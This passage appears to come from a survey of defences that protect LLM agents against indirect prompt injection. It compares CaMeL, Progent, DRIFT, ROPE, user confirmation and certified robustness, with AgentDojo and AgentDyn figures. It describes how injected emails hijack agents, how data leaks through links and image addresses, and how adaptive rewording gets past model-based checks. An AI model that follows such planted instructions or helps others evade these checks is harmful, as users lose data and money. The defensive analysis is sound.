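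CaMeL guarantees that planted text can't change the program's steps or put a value where the policies forbid it. The guarantee depends on correct policies and on trusting the user's request and the output of some tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programs use a subset of Python, whose features make it hard to prove where information can flow.

A false statement about the supplier's bank account can still end up in a summary. CaMeL can label the summary as untrustworthy but can't correct the statement. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest guarantees of this kind cover only attacks on an agent's steps and data, and that the model remains as likely as before to confuse data with instructions.

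CaMeL also checks one tool call at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule about a whole task. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security agent that must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the entire program before any tool runs, and has the model repair any program that breaks a rule. It may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops to check them.

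These protections make agents complete fewer tasks and use more tokens. In Li and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but GPT-4o mini completed only about 38% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 64% without a defence, and used about seven times as many tokens. On AgentDyn it completed none. CaMeL writes its program before reading any email, so it can't plan for a request such as "do what Bob's email asks".

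### Checking each tool call

Other defences let the agent read everything but check what it tries to do. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call and its arguments against a list of rules, and blocks any call that no rule allows. One rule might allow the agent to send email only to Bob's address.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if:

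A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow anything that the old one blocked. A logic program checks this, so an attacker can't change the result by persuasion. If the attacker gets the language model to propose a rule that allows email to an outsider, someone still has to approve the rule. Permission to email Bob may also need approval if the assistant finds his address only after the task begins.

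Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. To imitate a careless user, software approved every new permission in that test. The result therefore shows that the language model wrote good rules, but does not measure how well the approval requirement works. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every new permission, no attacks succeeded.

The guarantee depends on how good the rules are, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. Even correct rules can permit some attacks. For example, if the assistant is allowed to write to Bob, an attacker may get it to include a phishing link. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs or change only the text of an answer.

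DRIFT first uses a language model to read the request and list the expected tool calls and their arguments. If the agent departs from this plan, DRIFT allows calls that only read data. For riskier calls, another language model checks whether the departure fits the user's request. If it doesn't, the decision goes to the user. A third component filters the text the agent reads, removing instructions that conflict with the request.

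The table shows how each part affected GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo.

| Version | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan with approved departures | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| Plan, approved departures and removal of instructions | 57.3% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan blocked most attacks but also many ordinary tasks. Allowing approved departures from the plan restored most of the lost usefulness, but more than doubled the attack success rate. Removing suspicious instructions brought the rate down again, so DRIFT partly depends on recognising attacks. Li and colleagues included this component partly because some attacks, such as an instruction to recommend a particular hotel in the final answer, involve no tool call.

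That makes DRIFT more vulnerable to new wording, though in its developers' own adaptive tests the attack success rate rose only to about 2%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a program that rewrites injections according to which ones succeed. Against GPT-4o mini on three of AgentDojo's four suites, the program raised the success rate from 2.6% to 6.4%.

### Checking where a value came from

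A defence can also ignore the wording of an email and check who sent it. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to arguments that could cause harm, such as the recipient of an email or payment. It usually accepts a value only if the complete value appears in a trusted source, which may be the user's request, a verified sender the user named, or the user's own protected records.

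Before the agent reads any email, a language model uses the request to decide which trusted sources may supply each argument. For the request about Bob, ROPE could accept an address from a message that the mail system has verified as Bob's. It would reject an address that appears only in a stranger's email, even if the stranger claims to be Bob.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write will never reach an argument that ROPE guards in this way. They also prove that rewording the attack can't change ROPE's decision about a particular value. The main proof requires three things:

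- The mail system and other platforms identify sources correctly.
- The user's protected records contain no values from attackers.
- The designers have listed every tool and argument that could cause harm.

An attacker can still try to make the agent misuse a value from a trusted source. For example, the agent might send the notes to a colleague whose address the user mentioned for another purpose.

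In tests with AgentDojo's standard attack, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE across two benchmarks and several models. In 23 of them, the harm was entirely in the agent's message to the user, which recommended the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague. In the other seven, the user's request left a sensitive choice to text that the attacker could write. ROPE does not guard the text of a message or a choice that the user has handed over completely, so none of these cases contradicts the proofs.

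ROPE also blocks some harmless actions. One user asked an agent to download an electricity bill and pay it, but the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE could not distinguish the real number from one an attacker had inserted, so the bill went unpaid.

### Asking the user

A person can sometimes settle such cases. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation among Google's defences, along with cleaning web addresses and restricting how an assistant combines tools. If software outside the model enforces confirmation, a risky step can't go ahead unless the user agrees.

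Confirmation only helps if the user understands the request. It should display the actual recipient and attachments, because a hijacked assistant could describe them falsely. Even then, a user who doesn't know Bob's address may approve the wrong one. Confirmation also won't protect a user who reads the false statement about the supplier in a summary and makes the payment personally.

Frequent requests also encourage people to approve without reading. Suppose a user sees 20 requests a day and one in 500 is malicious. They would see a malicious one about every 25 days, after approving hundreds of harmless ones. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates required approval, which should make careful review easier. Shi and colleagues still list mistaken approvals and ambiguous requests among Progent's limitations.

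When a user's request is specific, fewer decisions depend on untrusted text. Ma and colleagues compared tasks by how much the user left open. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o mini in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside text determine the action, and in at most 63.9% where the user named the action. "Send Monday's notes to Bob at this address" is therefore safer than "do whatever Bob's email asks".

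### Certified robustness

Certified robustness also offers protection against attacks that nobody has seen. It is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter a model's answer. A common method for images, called randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the label that the model gives most often. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model gives the winning label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half, then no change smaller than this distance can alter the answer:

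R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so R grows as the model becomes more consistent. Testers estimate p from a large sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then R is about 1.16. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values, this covers every attack that changes each value by up to 5 steps on the 255-step scale, but not every attack within the usual limit of 8 steps, which can reach a distance of 1.74. A sticker that turns a black 8-by-8-pixel patch white has a distance of almost 14, so the certificate provides no information about it.

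Adding more noise (a larger σ) can extend the certificate, but it also makes pictures harder to classify. The defender doesn't have to know how an attacker searches for a harmful change, but does have to choose a set of changes that includes the ones attackers will make.

A similar certificate for emails might prove that changing any three words of a known malicious message can't get it past a filter, but an attacker could write a completely different message. ROPE's guarantee covers every possible wording because it restricts the value that reaches a tool, but it does not cover harms outside the arguments it guards. The designer of an email assistant can list its tools much more easily than the emails it might receive.

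### What these defences cost

Independent tests of system-level defences are useful because developers tend to choose conditions that suit their designs. Damianakis and Psounis tested Progent, DRIFT and ROPE with injections that AutoPI had used successfully against Qwen3.6-35B. They placed each defence around the same model and replayed one unchanged injection per scenario, once. In the 351 scenarios that all three defences support, 7.7% of the injections succeeded again with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE.

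The defences stopped more than 90% of attacks that had worked without them, but reduced success on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points. AutoPI did not adapt its injections to the defences, so its three success rates are lower bounds on what it could achieve.

The ranking could also change if the attacker adapted. DRIFT did best in the replay, but it relies partly on language models that judge text and actions, and an attacker can look for wording that misleads them. When ROPE's developers tested both defences on AgentDyn with another model, Qwen3-235B, rewriting the injections raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% but had almost no effect on the rate against ROPE. ROPE's higher rate in the replay may come from harmful links and recommendations, which it is not designed to stop.

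Damianakis and Psounis left CaMeL out of their tests because rewording an injection can't defeat CaMeL's separation of plan and data. A useful test would look for mistakes in CaMeL's policies or software, and for harms that its guarantee doesn't cover.

The loss of usefulness depends heavily on the tasks. GPT-4o mini completed 46.7% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks without a defence, 36.7% with ROPE, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. In the AutoDojo tests on AgentDojo, Progent and ROPE reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points. A company should measure the loss on its own users' requests, since a benchmark with simpler tasks could make the loss look very small.

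### Choosing what to restrict

None of these defences requires a list of malicious phrases, but their designers still need to know how attackers cause harm. The Slack AI attack leaked a key through a link in an answer. A designer unaware of this method might restrict outgoing email and treat links as harmless. The attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat sent data out through image addresses, even though loading an image appears only to bring data in. If ROPE's list of dangerous tools omitted one of these routes, its guarantee would not cover that route.

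Google also uses new attacks to update defences that don't depend on a model's judgement. Gavish describes a catalogue of weaknesses collected from red teams, outside researchers and public reports. Staff can respond by changing the rules for tools and web addresses, which is faster than retraining a model.

Designers also have to know which assets attackers want. A law firm may worry most about its clients' files, while a company that pays many suppliers may worry more about false bank details. Blocking the assistant from forwarding emails would help the law firm, but it would not stop an employee at the company from paying the wrong account after reading the assistant's false summary. The company would do better to confirm new bank details by calling the supplier on a number it already has.

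Finally, the company has to decide how much usefulness to give up. As with adversarial training, the answer depends on how often attackers try and how much damage they do. Suppose a defence costs $200 a day in unfinished tasks and lowers an attack's chance of success by 90 percentage points. If each successful attack costs $10,000, the defence is worth using when attackers try more than about once every 45 days.
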